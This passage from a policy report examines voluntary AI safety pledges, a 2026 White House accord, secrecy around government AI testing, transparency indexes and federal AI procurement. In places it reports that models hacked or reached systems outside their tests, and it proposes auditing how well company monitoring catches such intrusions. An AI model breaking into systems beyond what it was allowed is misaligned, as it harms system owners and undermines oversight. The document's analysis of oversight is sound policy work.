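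The study also can't show that the pledges caused any of this conduct. Wang and colleagues measured each company once, after it had signed, and had no comparison group of similar companies that hadn't. A company that scored 80% at the end of 2024 might have scored 75% without signing, in which case the pledge added little, or 40%, in which case it made a large difference. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the researchers suspect that the commitments were already a better fit for the first group's ordinary business. Applying the same 30 indicators to documents from before July 2023, and to companies that never signed, would give a better estimate of the effect.

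In an earlier check, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done in the year since they signed, and six replied. It found progress on testing and on marking AI-made content, and less on sharing information. The companies could include work they hadn't published, but the magazine had to rely on what they chose to tell it.

The researchers want future commitments to be precise, suited to the kind of company that signs them, and publicly verifiable. They suggest that each company report after six months on what it did for each promise, especially what it changed because of the pledge. Anthropic already had a web page matching its commitments to its actions. A company writes such a page itself, but critics can dispute the specific claims it contains.

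### After Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a frontier safety policy by February 2025 is much easier to check than the others, because it named a document and a date. METR, the non-profit tester, counted twelve companies with published policies in March 2025. Ten were among the 16 original signatories, and the other two, Nvidia and the coding company Magic, had signed later.

A company could meet the deadline without publishing a finished policy. In February 2025, xAI released a draft that applied only to future models. It said it would revise the draft within three months but took about six.

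Companies can also change their frameworks later. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training a model if it couldn't show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Both companies announced these changes. Neither change is clearly a breach, because the Seoul text lets each company set its own limits, but both weakened the original promise.

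The promise of openness has caused the clearest dispute. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its safety documentation until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. The commitments didn't say how soon after a launch a company must publish, so nobody could settle the dispute. The criticism did bring Google some bad publicity, which is how pledges without penalties are meant to be enforced.

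### The accord of September 2026

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the 2026 accord after talking to the House speaker, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner, according to Semafor and Politico reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and administration officials helped to shape the text. Meta signed the accord, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier pledges, attended the White House lunch on 29 September but did not sign.

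Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company commits to:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- have an independent "external auditor or evaluator" assess the same controls
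- set up an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explained that the point about hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached systems outside their tests. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies already did some of what the accord covers or had promised to. In 2023, all the signatories except xAI had promised outside testing.

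An internal team helps only if managers listen to it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The board committee could in principle catch executives ignoring such warnings, if the warnings reach it.

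Trump then appointed a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. Stan (2026) added in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and the national cyber director would run a working group on the accord, and that the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules.

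The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
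| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The last item is weaker than the others, because the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by then. Still, the dates are an improvement, since a journalist can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is.

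Nobody has defined who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, or how much access it needs. Even the most limited kind of audit would fit the wording. The audit doesn't have to be finished by any set date, so a company that signs a contract on 31 December and gets the report in 2029 will have met the deadline. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, which could be very low.

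The results go to the board committee. The companies have not promised to show them to the government or the public, although the accord claims that its controls will give the public confidence. Customers would have to trust a company's statement that its auditor was satisfied.

As The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out, the accord states no consequences for ignoring it, but the signatories may fear some anyway. In June the government used export controls to take Anthropic's best models off the market, and in October the task force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". But such pressure depends on officials' discretion, and it could fall as easily on a company that kept the accord as on one that didn't.

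### A promise that an outsider could check

The accord's third commitment is to have an auditor assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". A version that outsiders could check might read as follows, with invented numbers and dates:

> By 31 December 2026 the company will publish the name of an auditor that owns no shares in it and whose fee does not depend on the result. By 30 June 2027 the auditor will stage at least 200 varied attempts by the company's models, including unreleased ones, to enter systems without permission, and count how many the company's monitoring detects within an hour. By 31 July 2027 the company will publish a summary signed by the auditor, with that count and any limits on the auditor's access, and send the full report to the US centre.

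The company now promises to run a test of a stated size and to give the count as evidence in a signed summary. The public reads the summary, and the US centre reads the full report. On 1 August, anyone could check whether the company had published the summary. If the monitoring caught 190 of the 200 attempts, readers would know that it misses about 5% of attempts like those, give or take three percentage points.

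This version also has problems, because the auditor would have to keep the staged attempts secret beforehand, like benchmark questions, and the promise includes no minimum detection rate. Customers and officials would at least have a measured rate to use when debating what is good enough.

A bigger objection is that fewer companies would sign a more precise accord. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start and something "the whole industry could come to", and its vague wording probably made it easier to sign. A promise that binds only the most careful developers leaves out the ones that worry people most, but six signatures on a promise that almost any conduct would satisfy don't reduce much risk either. One compromise would be to keep the broad accord and let willing companies add precise versions, so that customers could see which companies had refused.

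### Do pledges bring laws or put them off?

The Biden administration presented the companies' 2023 pledges as a first step, and promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Biden issued the order that October, and the White House described it in a July 2024 statement as building on the companies' commitments. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* recounts. Nobody cancelled the pledges, but Congress never passed the legislation that was supposed to build on them.

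The Seoul commitments are better evidence that pledges can make later regulation easier. Once leading developers had published safety frameworks, they could hardly claim that writing one was impossible. California's 2025 law on frontier models and the EU's code of practice both call for such frameworks. The drawback of companies going first is that legislators adopted their practice of letting each developer set its own thresholds, so the Illinois auditors will have to work with those thresholds.

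Some in industry also think voluntary schemes turn into compulsory ones. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis of the June order on testing by the lobbying firm BGR, mentions continuing fears that the voluntary system would later become mandatory.

The present administration's statements support the opposite view. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, at the accord's launch, praised the preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu described the accord as Washington responding to a run of safety failures with self-regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and David Sacks, Trump's adviser, both welcomed the accord, but Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated the work as finished. The accord's text allows for both views,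 since it suggests that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law "over time".

Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. A pledge can hinder these measures if it gives politicians something to cite when voters ask for action. So far, members of Congress are still proposing legislation. Senator Schiff announced his bill to require approval of advanced models on 3 December, the same day the companies agreed their deadlines.

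It is hard to show that the accord has delayed a law on frontier models, because Congress had not passed one before the accord and Trump already opposed one. The record since 2023 suggests that pledges affect the content of later rules more than their timing. Legislators could make pledges less useful as an excuse for delay by naming a date on which they would act if companies did not fully keep them. The accord contains no such date, but the task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the companies' last deadline, so the task force could at least publish a list of the companies that met their deadlines.

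## What is published and what stays secret

The public may never see the audits that the September accord calls for, and government testers keep much of what they learn secret. Some of this secrecy protects people, because a test report can include a working method for breaking into a power company. The same report can also include scores that are safe to publish, so it makes more sense to decide who can read each part than to set one rule for the whole report.

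### Four groups of readers

One reasonable way to divide the material is this:

| Readers | What they should see |
|---|---|
| The public | Texts of testing agreements; rules for choosing and scoring tests; overall results with margins of error; what the developer changed |
| Vetted researchers | Retired test questions; records of test runs; details of flaws that developers have repaired |
| Legislators, in confidence | Full reports behind disputed decisions; classified thresholds; names of organisations with early access; officials' instructions to testers |
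| The testing body and the developer | Attack methods that still work; test questions still in use; model weights; trade secrets such as training methods |

Testing agreements are the easiest to publish. A notice period or a list of model versions doesn't help an attacker, and officials could black out the few lines that might, such as the location of a secure computer room.

Deciding who should see test results is harder, because the answer changes over time. A score for an unreleased model is commercially sensitive and might help a thief see that the model is worth stealing, but both concerns shrink once the model is on sale. Details of software flaws also become safer to share over time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Biological dangers don't fade in the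 same way, so if a model produces a usable recipe for a pathogen during a test, the testing body should not share it.

Companies tend to use the term "trade secret" broadly. In US law it means, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A cheaper way to train a model fits that definition, but a failed safety test is a poor fit because it offers little that a rival would gain by copying, even if the developer would prefer to keep it private.

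Confidential briefings for legislators are a weak check if they can't use what they learn. In July 2003, after a secret briefing on surveillance by the National Security Agency, Senator Jay Rockefeller sent the vice president a handwritten letter saying he could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff or lawyers, which the rules forbade. He kept a copy in a safe, and the public learned of the programme more than two years later from The New York Times. Legislators who read secret AI test results would need technical staff with security clearance and a way to object that does not depend on the officials they are objecting to.

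On 10 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues in Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic by letter for more information about their recent security lapses. Both companies sent some information, but neither was as open as the members had asked, according to Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but a letter from individual members doesn't oblige anyone to answer.

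### Checking a redacted summary

Most people will see only a summary with parts removed. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. A person who has read the full report can find out, and can warn the public without revealing the secret parts.

A full report might find that a model's filters blocked 98% of dangerous requests in English but only 71% in Kiswahili, while the developer's summary gives the English figure and blacks out the section on other languages as a trade secret. Every sentence in the summary could still be true. A checker with both versions would compare the numbers and check whether the stated reason justifies each removal. Here it doesn't, because a success rate doesn't reveal how the filter works. The checker would also ask whether the missing parts would change a reader's mind, as the Kiswahili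 figure surely would. A confidentiality agreement may stop the checker from publishing the 71%, but the checker could still refuse to certify the summary, or state publicly that it omits a result that weakens its main conclusion.

Anyone who checks a report's redactions needs a written right to publish their conclusions, agreed before they see the report. Otherwise the company can suppress their criticism along with the secret. METR did this kind of check when it reviewed the redactions in an Anthropic safety document. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report would also help, by preventing anyone from quietly replacing the report with a milder version later.

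### What California, New York and the EU require

No federal law requires American developers to publish safety information about frontier models, but California and New York have passed laws that do. The EU has its AI Act and the accompanying code of practice.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training; the main duties also require yearly revenue above $500 million | The same computing and revenue thresholds | All general-purpose models; extra duties for the most capable, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
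| For the public | A safety framework; a report on each new model | Much the same as California | A summary of training data; under the code, summaries of the safety framework and model report where needed to deal with serious risks |
| For officials | Summaries of risks from internal use | Much the same, plus a statement of who owns the company | The full framework and model report; technical documents on request |
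| Deadlines | Model report by release; framework changes within 30 days; internal-use summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Much the same | Notice within two weeks of reaching the higher threshold; framework within five working days of its completion; model report normally by release |
| Redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and other legal duties | Similar grounds | Public summaries can leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards; officials get full texts unless national security law forbids it |
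| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties began in August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026; models released before the duties began have until August 2027 |

(Incident reports, which all three systems also require, follow separate rules.)

Under SB 53, a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework breaks the law, though only California's attorney general can sue over such a violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. The dispute was about an ambiguous sentence in the framework,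 but outsiders could not have made the accusation if the framework had been private.

The California law focuses on catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer can therefore comply fully without telling the public anything about bias or how its chatbot treats distressed teenagers. Developers also choose their own tests, so their reports may be impossible to compare.

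New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments the following spring brought it close to California's law. A developer that already complies in California will have little new to publish, but it will deal with a new office in New York's financial regulator.

European officials see more of developers' safety documents than American officials do, though the European public may see less than the American public. Developers that follow the EU code give the AI Office their full safety documents, but have to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce serious risks. All developers must publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission's template for it includes a list of the web domains that supplied the most text. California developers publish their framework and model reports, but the state doesn't routinely get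 the unredacted versions. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. Nobody outside the company normally compares the published version with the original, as European officials can. California could close most of that gap by having an official read a random sample of the originals.

### Seven pages that the White House won't release

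The federal framework for testing frontier models is seven pages long and is titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Its length and title became public only because of a lawsuit. When the White House finished the framework in early August, an official told reporters that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone", according to press reports quoted in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four government bodies for the text under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request a federal agency's records. It sued on 1 September.

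The group wanted to know the procedure, which companies were taking part, the criteria for choosing trusted partners and the legal basis for the scheme. It said it did not want the classified benchmark or threshold. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, which the White House launched in July as a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws. GOLD EAGLE relies on legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats, and those were due to expire on 30 September. Congress therefore had to consider extending them without having seen the programme's terms.

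On 9 September more than two dozen organisations, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In their letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts but argued that the standards, requirements and structure should be public. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. The next day CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released it.

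The White House science office released the first records that month. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of document. The government declined to produce the key ones despite a September agreement with the group, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

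In a letter of 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list of records that came with the letter. The list includes the framework, a seven-page draft executive order, which the government cites as the record on legal authority, and 46 pages of messages telling developers which trusted partners could have early access to a model. It has no entry for the terms of joining GOLD EAGLE.

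The government has a good case for withholding some of these pages. It says the names of the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. A public list of everyone with early access to a powerful hacking model would also be useful to a thief. But publishing the criteria for choosing partners would not identify any of them. Officials have also already explained the voluntary procedure to a room full of companies, so it's hard to see why sharing it with the companies that weren't invited would be too dangerous.

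By early November neither side had moved, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

### How freedom-of-information law limits disclosure

FOIA has nine exemptions. Even when one applies, an agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the protected part, as the U.S. District Court for Colorado (2026) explained in a March ruling. The October letter says that none of the 60 pages contains a part that can be separated and released.

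The exemption for national security covers only properly classified information. In August the official described the framework as unclassified, but in October the government used this exemption to withhold it. The August remark may have been imprecise, or officials may have classified the framework between those dates. The rules allow them to classify a document even after someone has requested it, if senior officials approve. Judges can inspect the framework in private, but they usually defer to the government on what would endanger national security, so this is probably the hardest exemption for Protect Democracy to overcome.

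Exemption 5 protects internal discussion, including drafts, legal advice and the president's communications. Agencies are free to release what it covers, but the Freedom of the Press Foundation complains that they routinely use it to hide embarrassing material. The exemption should protect a finished framework less than a draft, because the Supreme Court held in 1975 that agencies can't use the protection for internal deliberation to hide rules they have adopted. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it widely. Protect Democracy could argue that the framework has also circulated too widely to count as private advice to the president.

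A third exemption, for confidential business information, matters more for test results. Before 2019, many courts asked whether releasing a company's information would substantially harm its competitive position. The Supreme Court rejected that test in a case about a newspaper's request for data on food stamps. The exemption now covers business information that a company keeps private and gave to the government under an assurance of privacy, though the Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary. A testing agreement that promises confidentiality therefore helps to shield whatever the developer hands over from later requests. An agreement could avoid this by listing at the start the results that both sides expect to publish.

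FOIA also applies only to federal agencies, so nobody can use it to get a developer's own files. It is slow for a subject that changes this quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra before the government had sent its October reply, so a ruling in Protect Democracy's favour might reveal rules that officials have already replaced. The British law has similar exemptions, but officials applying those for commercial harm and policy advice must also weigh the public interest in disclosure. This gives people seeking information from the AI Security Institute an argument that Americans mostly lack.

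### The end of public reports from the US centre

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the US centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Trump's order on testing. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's story. The centre could still test models and share results inside the government.

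The Journal's sources linked the pause to worries that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the newspaper that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which does not explain why the public should stop seeing test results. Some officials also thought that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing, so competition between offices may have contributed to the pause as much as concern about dangerous information.

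One of the clearest objections came from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, he asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported a role for the National Security Agency and took the danger of foreign theft and sabotage seriously. But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Publishing such comparisons also helps the administration promote American AI abroad.

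Concern about misuse is a poor reason to withhold a score or a statement that the developer fixed a flaw. The centre's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro gave detailed scores without explaining how to hack. Britain's AI Security Institute has since published results for a much more dangerous model, GPT-6.2 Astra, including its success rate and cost, so it evidently decided that a government could do this safely.

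Five months after the Journal's story, and three after Congress began to ask about the missing reports, the position was the same. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. (The silence may not be total, since the public does know that the centre assessed GLM-5.2, which came out in the month of the halt.)

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

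Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured how much AI developers disclose. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses about how it builds its main model, what the model does and how people use it. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) explains that seven of them submitted reports on their own models and that the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

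| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 |

Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports as its main finding that the average company score fell to 40. That average isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the researchers changed some of the questions in 2025 and added companies that disclose little, such as xAI, which tied for last place with the image company Midjourney at 14. The added companies can't account for the whole decline, since Meta's own score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

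IBM scored highest, at 95, which shows that a company can publish nearly everything the researchers ask for and stay in business. Its models are not at the frontier, though, so it may have fewer secrets that rivals want. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, and all five ranked in the middle. The paper suggests that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

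The Index measures how much a company discloses, so a developer could score well by describing a dangerous model in detail. It offers some evidence that scoring affects disclosure. Eight companies appeared in both of the first two editions, and their scores rose by 19 points on average. But the gains varied widely, with AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gaining 50 points and OpenAI gaining one. The researchers had also begun asking companies to submit information directly, which would have raised scores by itself. Meta's and Mistral's scores later fell, which suggests that any pressure the Index created didn't last.

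Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclose much more about the data, labour and computing behind their models. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies in this group scored about five times as many points on these topics, on average, as the other nine. With only four companies, one very open company has a large effect on the average. Still, business customers have lawyers who ask where the training data came from, and a supplier that refuses to answer may lose the contract.

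### Crash tests and restaurant grades

Ratings in other industries provide better evidence on whether publication changes what companies do. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, introduced a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Many cars that had done well in older tests did badly. By 2016, according to the institute, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those then earned the top rating. Because no regulation required the changes and manufacturers redesigned vehicles for the test, it is reasonable to credit much of the improvement to the published ratings.

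The institute then repeated the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had the top rating on the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn that rating on both sides. Some manufacturers had strengthened only the side that the institute tested. When the institute began to publish passenger-side ratings, manufacturers improved that side too. Similarly, an AI developer could easily improve a model only on what a public benchmark tests.

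Better crash ratings also correspond to fewer deaths in real crashes. *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (Teoh and Lund, 2011) found that when another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of vehicles with the best side rating were about 70% less likely to die than drivers of vehicles with the worst, after adjusting for differences such as the driver's age and the vehicle's weight. Nobody has yet shown that AI developers whose models do better on safety benchmarks cause less harm afterwards.

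The evidence that restaurant hygiene grades reduce harm is less solid than its reputation. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their last hygiene inspection near the entrance. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. For years this was a standard example of disclosure reducing harm.

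In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader rechecked the finding that hygiene grades reduced illness, and it did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began, so hospital admissions there would have fallen afterwards anyway. The same method found an equally large "effect" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Restaurants may well have become cleaner, but part of the rise in scores could also have come from more lenient inspectors. Ho had earlier found, in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so the grades gave diners almost no information.

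Weil, Fung and colleagues argue in *The Effectiveness of Regulatory Disclosure Policies* (2006) that disclosure works when people get the information when they are making a choice, can understand it and care enough to choose differently, and when companies notice and respond. A car buyer can compare two crash ratings in a minute and buy the safer car. A company choosing an AI model would have to read long safety reports in which each developer has picked its own tests, number of attempts and threshold for danger. SB 53 makes large developers publish such reports but doesn't make the reports comparable. A short table of results from one outside body, which ran the same tests on every model with the same budget, would probably influence more buyers than another hundred pages from each company.

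Even a perfect table of AI test results would give buyers less reason to act than crash ratings do, because the buyer of a safer car mainly protects the people inside it. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, the patients had no say in which model the agent's owner bought, and the owner may have been happy with a model that was good at hacking. Buyers will care about that kind of harm only if they have to pay for it, for example through their insurance or in court. Legislators and regulators could also act on published results, so a comparison is useful to them even if no customer reads it.

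## Contracts when the government is a customer

A government that buys an AI model can demand information that the public never gets, and can sue if the supplier breaks the contract. This can bind a developer more tightly than a pledge, but only if officials write the right terms and are willing to stop using a product their staff depend on. In 2026 the Pentagon used its position as a customer to push a developer into dropping safety limits, the opposite of what most advocates of oversight by contract want.

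### From solicitation to renewal

In an ordinary US purchase, a department publishes a solicitation, which describes the work and how officials will choose the winner. Companies submit proposals, officials score them, and a losing company can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, also has a catalogue of suppliers with pre-negotiated prices and terms, which departments can use to save time.

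The buyer then checks that the product works. A tax agency buying an assistant for its call centre could withhold 500 real questions from the supplier and refuse to pay unless the model answers 95% of them correctly. The agency also needs the right to repeat the test on each new version, because a developer may replace the model behind a product several times a year. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon and outside cloud companies similarly test each new model of Anthropic's Claude before approving it. They use prompts that resemble real work, and Anthropic doesn't supervise the tests.

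While staff use the product, the agency monitors errors and complaints, and before the contract ends it decides whether to renew. Officials can write oversight into the contract in at least five places:

| Term | What a workable version specifies | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and audit | Which versions the buyer may test, and which records an outsider may read | The buyer relies on the supplier's own results |
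| Incident notice | What counts as an incident, and a deadline in hours | Officials learn of a breach from the press |
| Limits on use | Forbidden uses, and who decides unclear cases | The two sides argue during an emergency |
| Data | Whether the supplier may train on government data, and when it must delete copies | Sensitive records help to build a commercial product |
| Leaving | Data in a usable format, and paid help with the move | Switching takes so long that the buyer renews |

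### Looser agreements for defence

The Pentagon often buys AI through an "other transaction agreement", a contract that is exempt from most procurement rules and meant to attract companies that avoid government work. Officials can negotiate nearly every term. If they chose a company competitively to build a prototype, they can also give it the production work without a second competition.

Outsiders learn less about these agreements than about standard contracts. The law exempts companies' proposals from freedom-of-information requests for five years, and a losing company can generally protest to the GAO only that officials should not have used this kind of agreement. The GAO can still examine most companies' records if the agreement is worth more than $5 million. Officials could use the flexibility to improve oversight by writing in testing rights that no standard clause provides, but the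 public usually can't see whether they did.

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements of this kind with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies may have received much less than the combined maximum of $800 million. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models. The agreements with eight companies for classified networks followed in May 2026.

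In August 2025 OpenAI offered civilian agencies ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Google soon undercut both with Gemini at 47 cents per agency, and xAI charged 42 cents for Grok. These prices let agencies try several products. But an agency that has paid $1 can't pressure a supplier by withholding payment, and may find it hard to leave when the price rises.

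### The federal rules

The White House budget office set the main rules for civilian agencies in two memoranda of April 2025. The one on buying AI covers solicitations issued since October 2025. It tells agencies to avoid dependence on one supplier, to keep the right to monitor and test what they buy, and to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. The other memorandum requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as a system that helps decide who gets a benefit, before using it. Officials can waive some of these requirements, and neither memorandum covers national security systems.

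A third memorandum, from December 2025, carries out Trump's order against "woke AI". Suppliers of language models must meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and give agencies basic documents about the model and a way to report bad answers. The documents are useful for oversight, but neutrality is hard to test, so a contract that depends on it gives officials a lot of discretion.

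The GSA spent most of 2026 writing a standard clause for AI contracts. Its first draft, published a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, would have made suppliers license their systems irrevocably for "any lawful" purpose. The draft would also have barred a system from refusing tasks because of the supplier's own policies, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) adds that the clause would have overridden terms of sale the government had already accepted. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) notes that the GSA bypassed the usual rulemaking process and left very little time for comments.

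The June redraft was much narrower. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the clause as now concerning government data that suppliers process through language models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the GSA pulled back from the sweeping licence and promised suppliers written notice and a chance to fix a breach before ending a contract for cause. The redraft also let suppliers leave trade secrets out of the documents they must provide. This could become a large gap if suppliers interpret "trade secrets" as broadly as they do elsewhere.

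Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to the clause, partly because it might exclude open models (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA issued the final text on 1 October as a "deviation", which contracting officials can use before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

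### What government auditors found

The GAO's reports suggest that many agencies would struggle to enforce such terms because they don't have good records of the AI they use. In December 2023 it reported that 20 of 23 large civilian agencies had listed about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, but only five of the 20 had supplied complete information. In 2024 it found that one of the two cybersecurity uses on the Department of Homeland Security's list wasn't AI. Meanwhile, 11 agencies the GAO examined went from 32 uses of generative AI in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

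In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI. In January 2026 it reported that the Pentagon, the General Services Administration and the departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs weren't systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. A department that negotiates poor data terms could therefore repeat the mistake in its next contract, and other departments couldn't easily learn from it.

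These findings concern paperwork and don't show that a purchased model harmed anyone. But an agency that doesn't know which of its offices use a model can't tell them to stop using it when the supplier reports a flaw.

### A British contrast

In 2023 NHS England, which runs the English health service, awarded a group led by Palantir a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years for software that combines hospital data. It published the contract with more than 400 of the 586 pages blacked out.

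A British law in force since February 2025 requires public bodies to publish most contracts above £5 million, set at least three performance indicators for each, and report performance against them at least once a year. It has exceptions for commercial secrets and national security. US agencies publish the supplier and value of most contracts but have no general duty to publish the text.

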